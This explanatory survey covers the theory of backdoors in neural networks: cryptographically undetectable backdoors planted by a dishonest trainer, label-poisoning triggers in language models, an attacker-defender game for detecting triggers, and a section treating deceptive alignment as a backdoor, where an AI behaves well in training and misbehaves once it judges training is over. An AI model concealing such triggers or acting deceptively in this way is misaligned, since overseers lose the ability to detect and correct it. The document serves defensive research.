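A rebuilt program can also be as hard for a person to understand as the original. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a preprint by Kaneko (2026), considers an attacker who changes labels in a model's training data so that the model misbehaves on inputs that meet a hidden condition. If the condition affects training only through the labels, then the training procedure is itself a learner for the condition, because it turns labelled examples into a program that recognises it. A defender who has as many labelled examples from the same source can run the training again and recover the condition with the same accuracy. So any condition that can be installed this way can also feasibly be reconstructed. But the reconstruction is another trained network, with weights as hard to read as those of the original.

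Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the hidden condition depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it depended on a random key believed to be infeasible to recover, both stayed at chance. This matches the theorem, though a failure to learn within one experiment's budget is weaker evidence than a proof. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the misbehaviour, and reading the weights does not provide them.

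In *Endogenous Interpretation*, a working paper about conventional software, Nappa (2026) distinguishes the information that rewriting a program must preserve from the information it may destroy. If the rewritten program behaves as before, it must still contain the information needed to reproduce that behaviour. It may lose names, data types, the division into modules and the programmer's intentions, and a learner that sees only outputs can't restore them. Human readers often want this kind of information about a network.

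### Honest and tampered training

Many functions that networks can compute are not exactly learnable, so a trainer may be able to conceal behaviour in a network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise account of how well a dishonest trainer could do this. A backdoor lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. It is undetectable if no fast algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one with more than negligible advantage. Undetectability can be black-box or white-box, depending on the algorithm's access to the model.

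In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but such checks miss rare inputs. The company could sell customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval.

Three related results cover other classes of model. Kalavasis and colleagues studied networks that a company trains in any way it likes and obfuscates before release. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), in *Spoofing Generalization*, studied models that appear to generalise but fit only their training data and do no better than chance on anything else. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, obtained a result for deep networks that holds even against testers with unlimited time.

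| Result | Models covered | What the tester has | Assumption | What the tester cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, general case | any classifier | outputs | one-way functions exist | tell tampered from original |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine case | one hidden layer of random cosine neurons | weights, training data and random numbers | some lattice problems are hard in the worst case | tell tampered from honest |
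| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU case | one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | weights, training data and random numbers | it is hard to find a clique hidden in a random graph | tell tampered from honest |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | any trained network, after obfuscation | weights | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | tell tampered from honest |
| Moitra and colleagues, strong version | programs in general | code and training data | indistinguishability obfuscation and unique signatures exist | tell perfect accuracy from 50% |
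| Moitra and colleagues, weak version | programs in general | code and training data, but less time than the builder | none | tell near-perfect accuracy from about 50% |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a fixed random first layer | weights and unlimited time | none for undetectability | tell tampered from honest, up to a small error |

In a unique signature scheme, each message has exactly one valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check.

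Worst-case theorems like those for circuit discovery would not be enough for such results, because a dishonest trainer needs instances that fast algorithms nearly always fail to solve. Lattice problems are useful because cryptographers have proved that some of them are as hard on average as others are in the worst case.

Moitra and colleagues consider a model that is perfect with probability one half and otherwise no better than a coin flip. They show that no fast tester can tell which it is with more than two-thirds accuracy. The tester can recognise a valid input but can't generate new ones from the same source. With fresh labelled data, it could settle the question by measuring the model's accuracy. Moitra and colleagues connect this result to attempts to bound a network's error on new data by a simple formula computed from its weights. Under their assumptions, no quickly computable formula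 can separate good models from bad ones in general, though one might still work on the models that ordinary training produces.

For the classes with white-box results, no fast test can recognise an honestly trained model. A test that reads the weights and passes 99% of honest models must also pass about 99% of tampered ones. If it passed noticeably fewer, it would distinguish the two, which the theorems rule out. This applies to any interpretability method that runs in polynomial time and gives a pass-or-fail verdict, whatever features of the weights it uses.

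Goldwasser and colleagues also derive a consequence for robustness. Suppose an honest training procedure in one of these classes guaranteed that no small change to an input could alter the model's answer. A dishonest trainer could then produce networks in which some small change to any input would alter the answer, and no fast algorithm could distinguish them from the honest ones. Any fast method that certified the honest networks as robust from their weights would therefore also certify the tampered ones.

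Whether the training history helps to catch a dishonest trainer depends on who controls that history, and even a complete record may not help. In the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Revealing these numbers afterwards doesn't expose the tampering, because no fast test can distinguish them from properly random ones. It would help if the client supplied the numbers and the trainer had to prove that it used them.

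### Limits of the results

Both the cosine and ReLU cases depend on a hidden layer that keeps its random initial weights while training sets only the output weights. The cosine case also needs a special algebraic structure. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* notes that the network uses cosine because it is periodic, and lists a more general method with less imposed structure as an open problem. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept because gradient descent never changes the hidden weights, and they leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* described the focus on relatively simple models as one of the trade-offs for mathematical rigour.

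Another problem with the cosine backdoor is that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key holder can. Aaronson reports that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have pointed out "technical issues" with the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, but he doesn't explain them. Bogdanov and colleagues, who include Vafa, describe this one and credit it to Christ and Gunn. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with the best that a fast attacker can do without the key, so a strength above one means that the key gives an advantage. The cosine backdoor has a strength below one.

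The attack undermines the idea that the trainer has a secret power no one else has, at least for this class of networks. It doesn't refute the claim that honest and tampered networks are indistinguishable. If that claim holds, honest cosine networks must be about as vulnerable as tampered ones, because otherwise running the attack would be a fast way to tell them apart.

The result by Kalavasis and colleagues applies to networks of any depth, but only once they have been obfuscated. As Bogdanov and colleagues point out, even the honest models in this result must contain obfuscated circuits, and no developer trains models like that. The theorem would matter if companies began to obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets or private data, which is the motivation Kalavasis and colleagues give. For now, indistinguishability obfuscation requires too much computation for companies to do this.

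The backdoor built by Bogdanov and colleagues comes closer to ordinary deep learning, but it has three constraints. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a different input with almost the same output. The honest and tampered distributions over networks differ by roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If n is ten thousand times m, the difference is about 1%, and no test of any kind can tell the distributions apart by more than that.

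The consequence for honest models matters more to the question of trained networks. Every network that meets the three constraints has pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, because compression maps many inputs into a small space. If the underlying lattice problems are hard, no fast algorithm can find a pair as close as those the trainer's key provides. This average-case hardness result doesn't need an adversary, and it applies to networks whose later layers have been trained on real data. But the hardness comes entirely from the first layer, which is never trained, so the result is evidence about random weights. Gradient descent might remove the hardness if it could adjust that layer too.

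In all of these results, someone chose the tampered model's weights or random numbers in order to deceive, so none of the models came from ordinary training. Kaneko's theorem helps explain why the tampering did not rely on altered labels alone, since a condition that is infeasible to learn is also infeasible to install by altering labels. This rules out one way that data could produce a cryptographically hidden condition, but it doesn't show that the weights found by gradient descent are readable.

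A model's owner may also be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the task, the owner can counter small changes to inputs by adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. The owner has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Aaronson likewise notes that an undetectable backdoor might still be removable, and suggests asking when a model could remove one only by losing some of its own capabilities.

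## Detecting a hidden trigger

Undetectable backdoors defeat a tester who has to judge a whole model. The model's owner can also judge each input as it arrives, which may be easier because any trigger is then present in the input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender's chances depend closely on whether the functions in the game are learnable, even though learning is not part of the rules.

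### The rules of the game

The game starts from a fixed class of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1, such as all the functions that networks of some architecture can compute. It has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from the class and a distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
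3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description, run it on any input and draw more random inputs. It must then accept or reject the input it received.

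The defender should accept in the first case and reject in the second. The defender also wins in the second case if the attacker found no f* that meets the conditions. Guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defense strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Real attackers usually pick their own triggers, so the second move needs justification. Without that move, the defender would generally have no chance, because the attacker could take two functions that differ on very few inputs and make one of those inputs the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender couldn't tell which one had been altered.

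It also matters that the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one n-bit string, like a password check, and all inputs are equally likely. If the attacker saw the trigger first, it could choose f to output 1 on the trigger and f* to output 1 on some other random string, which would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. The defender could then only guess which function it had, because in both cases it would receive a function that outputs 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated input on which the function outputs 0. When the attacker has to choose f first, f almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger, so f* has to output 1 there. The defender can reject the function whenever it outputs 1 on the given input and will almost never be wrong.

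### Learning a fresh copy

In the main defence, the defender draws random inputs, labels them by running the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to train a fresh copy on these examples alone. To judge an input, the defender runs both functions on it and rejects it if their outputs differ.

If the defender has the original function f and a random input, the copy is probably right on that input, so it agrees with f. If the defender has the altered function f* and the trigger, the random examples probably include no input on which f and f* differ. The examples are then the same as those f would have produced, so the learner produces a copy of f. Since the trigger is a random input that the attacker did not choose, the copy probably gives f's answer on it. f* gives the opposite answer, so the defender rejects.

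A guarantee of approximate correctness can therefore help even with rare inputs. The copy may be wrong on some inputs, but an attacker who can't choose the trigger can't ensure that it is one of them.

The number of examples this takes depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, it contains a function that gives those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the class of functions that output 1 when a number exceeds some threshold has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single number, because the threshold can lie on either side of it, but it shatters no pair, because none of its functions outputs 1 on the smaller number and 0 on the larger. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to the Alignment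 Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that, for a class of VC dimension d, some learner can predict the label of a random input from m − 1 other random examples with an error rate of at most d/m. Suppose d = 100, ε = 10⁻⁸ and m = 100,000. The learner's error rate is then at most 0.001. The chance that the examples include an input where f and f* differ is at most about mε, which is also 0.001. So the defender wrongly rejects at most one ordinary input in a thousand and misses at most about two triggers in a thousand. Using more examples would lower the bound on the learner's error rate but raise the chance of including an input where f and f* differ.

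Voting avoids this trade-off. Christiano and colleagues adapt a method by Hanneke and others in which the defender trains many copies on separate samples and takes a majority vote. Each copy can then use about 1/(5ε) examples, or 20 million here. Up to a fifth of the copies may be trained on a misleading example, but this happens independently for each copy, so with enough copies it almost never affects the majority. The learner's own errors don't average out in the same way, since every copy may get the same input wrong. But with so many examples these errors are rare, and the defender's overall chance of losing is at most 15dε, or 0.000015 here.

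No defender can do much better in general. The attacker can take d inputs that the class shatters, make them equally likely, choose a random labelling as f, and flip the trigger's label to get f*. The result is another random labelling, indistinguishable from an untouched one. With d = 100, f and f* differ on 1% of inputs, so at ε = 0.01 the defender can only guess. For smaller ε, the attacker can give each of 99 inputs probability ε and put the rest on the hundredth. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the defender then loses with probability at least about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The threshold for ε is therefore 1/d, up to a constant factor. The defender can almost always win if ε is far below this threshold, and has no reliable method otherwise.

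### Defenders with limited time

The learner in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ) for some polynomial p. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can replace the slow learner with the fast PAC learner and the rest of the proof still holds.

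This doesn't help for arbitrary programs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) notes that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any polynomial-size circuit, but the algorithm takes exponential time. A defender with unlimited time can therefore protect circuits when ε is small enough. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defender cannot do this if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

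The attacker uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be punctured at a chosen input. The punctured key gives the right output everywhere else, but no fast algorithm that has it can tell the output at the chosen input from a random bit. The original f is an obfuscated circuit that contains the full key. Once the attacker knows the trigger, it builds f* by puncturing the key there, writing in the wrong answer, and obfuscating the result.

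The argument uses a third circuit that, like f*, contains the punctured key, but has the right answer written in. This circuit computes the same function as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the written-in bit, and nobody with just the punctured key can quickly tell whether that bit is right. Distinguishing f from f* would therefore require breaking either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom function. The two functions differ on only one of 2ⁿ inputs, so the attack works even when ε is tiny. Because circuits can be translated into networks, the class of all polynomial-size networks isn't efficiently defendable either, under the same assumptions.

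### Decision trees

A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that needs no learning when all inputs are equally likely. The defender runs the tree once on the suspect input, counts the different bits it reads, and rejects the input if there are too many.

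Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. A random input reaches a particular leaf that depends on k different bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ. When k is 17 or more, this is below 0.00001, so all such leaves together receive less than 1% of inputs. The defender rejects any input whose leaf depends on 17 or more bits, and wrongly rejects an honest input less than 1% of the time.

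Any input that matches the trigger on every bit checked along the trigger's paths through the original and altered trees reaches the same two leaves as the trigger. The trees give different outputs on the trigger, so they differ on all of these inputs. If the trees differ on fewer than one input in 10¹⁰, the two paths together must check at least 34 bits. The trigger is random, so its path in the original tree almost certainly checks at most 16. Its path in the altered tree must then check at least 18, so the defender rejects.

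This defence uses no random examples and takes about as long as running the tree once, whereas any learner needs many examples. Decision trees show that defence can be faster than learning, but not that defence is possible where fast learning is impossible. Nobody seems to know whether a fast algorithm can learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone, but a fast algorithm can learn them if it can also choose inputs and see the outputs. The defender can do this because it has the tree, so the fresh-copy method would also work, but more slowly.

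The depth test also differs from learning because it examines how the tree reaches its answer on the suspect input. Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic". They are the closest to what interpretability researchers hope to do with networks, which is to notice when an output has an unusual cause.

### Between learnability and obfuscation

Defendability is one formal way a class of programs could differ from arbitrary programs without being easy to learn. Every efficiently learnable class is defendable, but classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs are not. Defending a network requires much less than fully explaining it, because the defender only has to judge whether one output departs from the network's usual behavior.

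Christiano and colleagues proved that some defendable classes are not learnable, but their example relies on a random oracle, an idealised source of random answers that every program can consult. Their class contains 2ⁿ functions with unrelated random outputs. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can never find a valid f* and the defender can always accept. No fast learner can predict the outputs because they have no pattern.

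They also give a version in which the attacker does have valid moves. Each function may have one exceptional input, but its description lists that input openly, so the defender only has to check whether the suspect input matches it. As with the obfuscated circuits, the attacker changes the answer on a single input of a function that nobody can learn. The difference is that the obfuscated circuits are encoded in a way that hides the change.

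These examples are artificial, and no one has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. UK AISI lists finding one as a central theoretical challenge for work on backdoors. Christiano and colleagues suggest as a candidate circuits of logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to Boolean formulas of polynomial size. Cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast algorithm can learn these, but nobody knows whether they are defendable.

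One might try to defend formulas by checking whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample. Take the formula "x₃ AND x₄" as the original, and this as the altered version:

((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂ OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃

Multiplied out, it becomes "(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄)". It differs from the original only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. The pattern extends to n bits, where the two formulas still differ on only one input. Yet on random inputs, every gate of the nested version receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. In the multiplied-out version, the first group of ANDs outputs 1 on only one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which would reveal the trigger. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it,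 and it is unclear how to choose the right rewriting in general.

Trained networks might be easier to defend than arbitrary circuits because the attacker may have less freedom. In the game, the attacker can choose any altered function in the class. Kaneko points out that an attacker who can only change training labels can't do this, and so can't use the obfuscated construction. An attacker who can edit the weights directly can still use it.

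Kaneko also tested whether a defender can find example triggers using the model itself. The language models in this experiment misbehaved when an input contained every string in a chosen set. An existing search method called Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and the defender ran the model to see which ones worked. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples to reconstruct the condition than it did when given correct labels from the start. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed within the limit of 10,000. Simple conditions in ordinary fine-tuned models can therefore be recovered without known triggers, but the search was given the exact malicious response to look for, which a real defender might not know.

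### Repair without detection

A defender may be able to remove a trigger's effect without identifying the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The paper's methods build on an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two results. Each request looks random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong.

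Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for a suspect input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most such inputs, so the defender can extend a straight line through the two outputs to estimate the answer at the suspect point. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The method needs no new training data, and the number of times it runs the model doesn't grow with the number of input features, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are features. But extending the line can magnify small errors by a factor proportional to the number of features.

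A similar method works for polynomials, and another repairs a whole model when the correct outputs are close to a shallow decision tree or a function of only a few input bits. If the function depends on about log n of the n input bits, the repair takes polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples. A suspect model can therefore help even someone who doesn't trust it, because its mostly correct answers make repairing it easier than learning the function from scratch.

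In the trigger game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the input is random. In the setting Goldwasser and colleagues study, the attacker can choose the input but has no control over the distribution or the correct answers. This models triggers more realistically, but it requires a strong assumption about the task. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as they show, no repair method can outperform retraining on every distribution. Nobody has shown that recognising images or predicting text has the kind of structure these methods need.

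The attacker's freedom to choose the input also weakens the noise-averaging defence against backdoors. An attacker who targets one input can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. The new methods avoid this by running the model on inputs that are usually far from the suspect one. They don't use the weights, so their success would show that a task has helpful structure, not that the network is readable.

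### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might work out what its training rewards, behave well while it appears to be in training, and misbehave when it detects signs that training is over. Here the original function is a system that behaves well everywhere, the altered function is the deceptive system, and the trigger is an input that makes it misbehave. The training process takes the place of a human attacker.

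The 1/d threshold looks encouraging here. If a model has about as many training examples as weights, misbehaviour on more than a fraction 1/d of inputs would show up often during training, and further training would tend to remove it. Any deception that survived would probably be rare enough for a defender with unlimited time to detect.

But the fresh-copy defence relies on the trigger being random, whereas a deceptive system would misbehave on inputs where it had judged this to be safe. A fresh copy might also become deceptive, because a similar learning process would produce it. The Alignment Research Center therefore suspects that the defence exploits a flaw in the analogy. It has similar doubts about methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one, since training may favour deceptive strategies because they are general. Christiano and colleagues think mechanistic defences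 seem more promising, because they could look for the reasoning that leads a system to conclude that it is no longer in training. So far, they have few examples of such defences.

The theorem about obfuscated circuits is also only a loose guide to this problem. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key, though trained networks are already hard to read in a less formal sense. In the theorem, a defender who had the original key could easily find the trigger by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the circuit's. Similarly, a developer has the training data and can record the whole training process. The Alignment Research Center proposes a version of the game in which the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, to test whether this would make detection feasible. It also suggests limiting the attacker's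 computing time, or letting the attacker choose the trigger from inputs that meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

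## Parities and pseudorandom functions

Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from examples. Gradient descent is a fast algorithm that learns from examples, so one could argue that ordinary training shouldn't produce pseudorandom functions. On this argument, a network found by gradient descent cannot be cryptographic, and there is less reason to fear that it contains something no reader could uncover. The premises support a narrower conclusion than this.

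### Functions that no training can find

A fast learner for pseudorandom functions could be used to break them. To test whether a function with one-bit outputs is pseudorandom or truly random, an attacker could collect its outputs on many random inputs, train the learner on half of them and test it on the rest. The learner would get about 50% right on a truly random function, so a noticeably higher score would show that the function is pseudorandom. No fast algorithm can tell the two apart without the key, so no fast learner can do noticeably better than 50% on a pseudorandom function. This holds however the learner works or picks its inputs, so it covers gradient descent on every architecture.

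*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) traces this connection to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Valiant proved similar limits on learning simpler classes, including Boolean formulas, assuming that problems such as factoring are hard.

Those results concern inputs made of bits. Chen and colleagues study ReLU networks whose inputs are real numbers drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with no errors in the labels. The learner may output any program that approximates the network closely. They prove three limits on fast learners:

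| What the learner gets | Networks it cannot learn in general | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| averages over the data, each with a small error | two hidden layers | none |
| random labelled examples | two hidden layers | learning with rounding is hard |
| outputs on inputs of its choice | a larger, fixed number of hidden layers | decisional Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors is hard |

In learning with rounding, someone multiplies random vectors by a secret vector, keeps only the remainders modulo some number q, and rounds them. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm, or here even a slightly slower one, can tell the results from random numbers. Learning with errors is similar but adds small random errors instead of rounding, and decisional Diffie–Hellman is an assumption about powers of numbers in certain groups. The first result needs no such assumption because it applies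 only to learners that work from averages. Chen and colleagues note that these learners include almost every method with a proven guarantee for learning networks.

The proofs start from a function of bits that is hard to learn and treat the sign of each real input as a bit. ReLU networks can't reproduce the sign function's jump at zero, so the construction pushes the output to zero whenever some input is too close to zero. Giving each bit a random magnitude turns examples of the bit function into examples for the network. A fast learning algorithm for the networks would therefore also work for the bit function.

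Networks can therefore be hard to learn even when the inputs aren't contrived, but the networks themselves must be designed. For networks with one hidden layer, every known polynomial-time learner that uses Gaussian examples needs extra conditions on the network, and nobody knows whether one could work without them.

### Parity and statistical queries

Gradient descent also does poorly on some functions that other fast algorithms learn easily. The standard example is a parity function, which takes n bits and outputs whether a fixed subset of k of them contains an odd number of 1s. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 such functions. Each random labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 25 examples almost always leave only the right one.

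Finding the set is also easy. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, with 50 unknowns that record which bits belong to the set. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, solves the equations in roughly n³ steps, however large k is.

Gradient descent improves a guess a little at a time, but a nearly correct guess about a parity scores no better than any other wrong guess. Suppose the relevant bits are 4, 17 and 31, and the guess is 4, 17 and 32. The two parities agree exactly when bits 31 and 32 are equal, which happens on half of all inputs. Every other wrong guess also agrees on half of them, so accuracy doesn't show that two of the three bits are right. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) gives a similar reason why neural networks have trouble breaking ciphers: an almost correct decryption looks as random as a wrong one,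 so training has no gradient to follow.

If all bits and labels are written as +1 or −1, then for a simple measure of error, the gradient for each weight is, apart from its sign, the average over the data of the label times some quantity that the network computes from the input. This average is the correlation between the quantity and the parity that gives the labels. Different parities are uncorrelated, so if the quantity stays between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. With 19,600 parities, the average square is at most 1/19,600, so the typical correlation is at most 1/140. For 10 bits out of 50, there are about 10 billion parities, and the limit is about 1/100,000. Measuring an average that precisely takes about 10 billion examples.

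Kearns built a general model of learning from such averages, called the statistical query model. The learner chooses a quantity that depends on the input and the label, and receives its average to within some tolerance. It never sees individual examples. Noisy gradient descent on large batches fits this model because each gradient is a list of averages.

With a tolerance of 1/10, the same answer to a query is acceptable for all but at most 100 candidate parities, because no bounded quantity has a correlation above 1/10 with more than 100 of them. That answer rules out at most 100 candidates, so the learner may need about 196 queries to find which 3 of 50 bits the parity uses, and about 100 million to find which 10.

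This bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination because it uses each example exactly, but it fails if even a small share of the labels is wrong. Researchers believe that every algorithm for learning parities from noisy labels needs time at least n raised to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

A parity of 25 bits out of 50 thus has a short description, a small network that computes it and a fast algorithm that learns it, but ordinary gradient descent has practically no chance of finding it. This strengthens the case that training reaches only a limited set of functions.

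### How gradient descent finds small parities

When k is small, the signal is weak but usable. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. For 15 network designs and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, SGD with a suitable learning rate reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs. Transformers also succeeded, but needed batches of at least 16 and a different optimiser. Four-layer networks also learned parities of 7 bits out of 30, of which there are about two million, within 500,000 steps.

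Training does not seem to be a random search, even though accuracy stays near 50% for a long time and then jumps to 100%. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but over a million runs none did. Widening the networks also sped up training much less than it would have if each neuron were searching independently.

In a small example, there are five inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 is initially active when most of the inputs are +1. A gradient step averaged over all 32 input combinations increases each of the first two weights in proportion to 3/16 and decreases each of the others in proportion to 1/16. The gradient therefore distinguishes the two relevant inputs from the others, even though the neuron can't compute the parity.

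The difference shrinks as the number of inputs n grows, roughly as 1/n^((k − 1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k − 1). SGD accumulates this difference step by step. Barak and colleagues plotted the weights during training and saw the relevant ones grow steadily while accuracy stayed flat. White-box access during training therefore revealed progress that no test of the outputs could detect. In the simplest networks they plotted, the relevant weights ended up larger than the rest, so someone inspecting the weights could identify the hidden set.

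Gradient descent also worked on the problem with 3 bits out of 50 when 49% of the labels were flipped at random. Gaussian elimination fails with that much noise, so the networks were not solving the equations by elimination. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, and faster than that for larger n, so gradient descent needed roughly as much computation as a search through all the candidates.

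Later work has narrowed the gap between these experiments and the theory. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a result by Kou and colleagues that a variant of SGD using only the sign of each gradient learns a parity of k bits out of d in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of d. Each batch needs about d to the power k − 1 examples, which for 3 bits out of 50 is around 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes this as matching the statistical query bound.

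*Sometimes less is more* also connects the difficulty to the "staircase property" that Abbe and colleagues introduced in 2021. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has this property: SGD can learn x₁ from the first term, use it to find x₂, and then use both to find x₃. The parity x₁x₂x₃ contains only the last term, so SGD has no simpler term to learn first. For two-layer networks, the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for SGD to learn functions of a few bits quickly.

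### Networks designed to learn, and data that include the steps

The limits on learning parities depend on how the network is initialized. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Given such an algorithm, one can quickly build a network and initial weights, without knowing the target function, so that training on one example at a time almost matches the algorithm's accuracy. The weights serve as memory, and the training steps run the algorithm. Such a network could learn a parity of 25 bits by imitating Gaussian elimination, and it tolerates a small amount of noise in the gradients.

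This fails if each step averages over a large batch and the gradients contain some noise. For that case Abbe and Sandon prove a bound for every architecture and every choice of initial weights:

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here m is the batch size, σ is the amount of noise, and J measures how large the gradients would be in total if the labels were random. C is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the class, and it equals 1/19,600 for parities of 3 bits out of 50. If C is tiny and m is huge, the error stays close to one half unless training is very long or almost free of noise. When m is 1, the bracket is larger than 1 and the bound is not useful, because the gradient from a single example can encode details of that example in the weights.

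So if trained networks can learn less than fast algorithms can, the cause must be ordinary architectures, ordinary initial weights, or averaging. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random initial weights do limit what networks can learn. They expect both SGD and full gradient descent to fail on any function that has almost no correlation with the output of a randomly initialised network. Developers don't start from specially built weights, but they often fine-tune models that already carry out complicated computations, which the conjecture doesn't cover. Training can't learn pseudorandom functions in any of these cases, because no fast algorithm can learn them.

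What a network can learn also depends on its training data. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach proved that even a linear model can learn any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if the training data include every intermediate step. For a parity of 10 bits out of 50, the steps could be the running parity after each relevant bit. Each new value combines the previous one with a single input bit, so the learner has at most 50 candidates per step, or 500 in all, instead of about 10 billion possible sets of 10 bits.

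*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) proves that transformers can learn sparse parities through such chains. They learn the steps one after another with supervised fine-tuning and all at once with reinforcement learning. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) avoids writing the steps into each example. It trains a transformer to predict the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, and lets it reuse an internal summary from the previous stage. The theoretical analysis assumes that each earlier summary is perfectly accurate. The training data still provide a lot of help, since each stage supplies correct labels for a shorter version of the problem.

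### Transformers trained on random-number generators

Pseudorandom number generators provide a practical test of what training can find. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which multiply the last number by a, add c and keep the remainder modulo m. The models could continue sequences with values of a and c that were not in the training data, for a fixed m as large as 2³² and for new values of m up to 2¹⁶.

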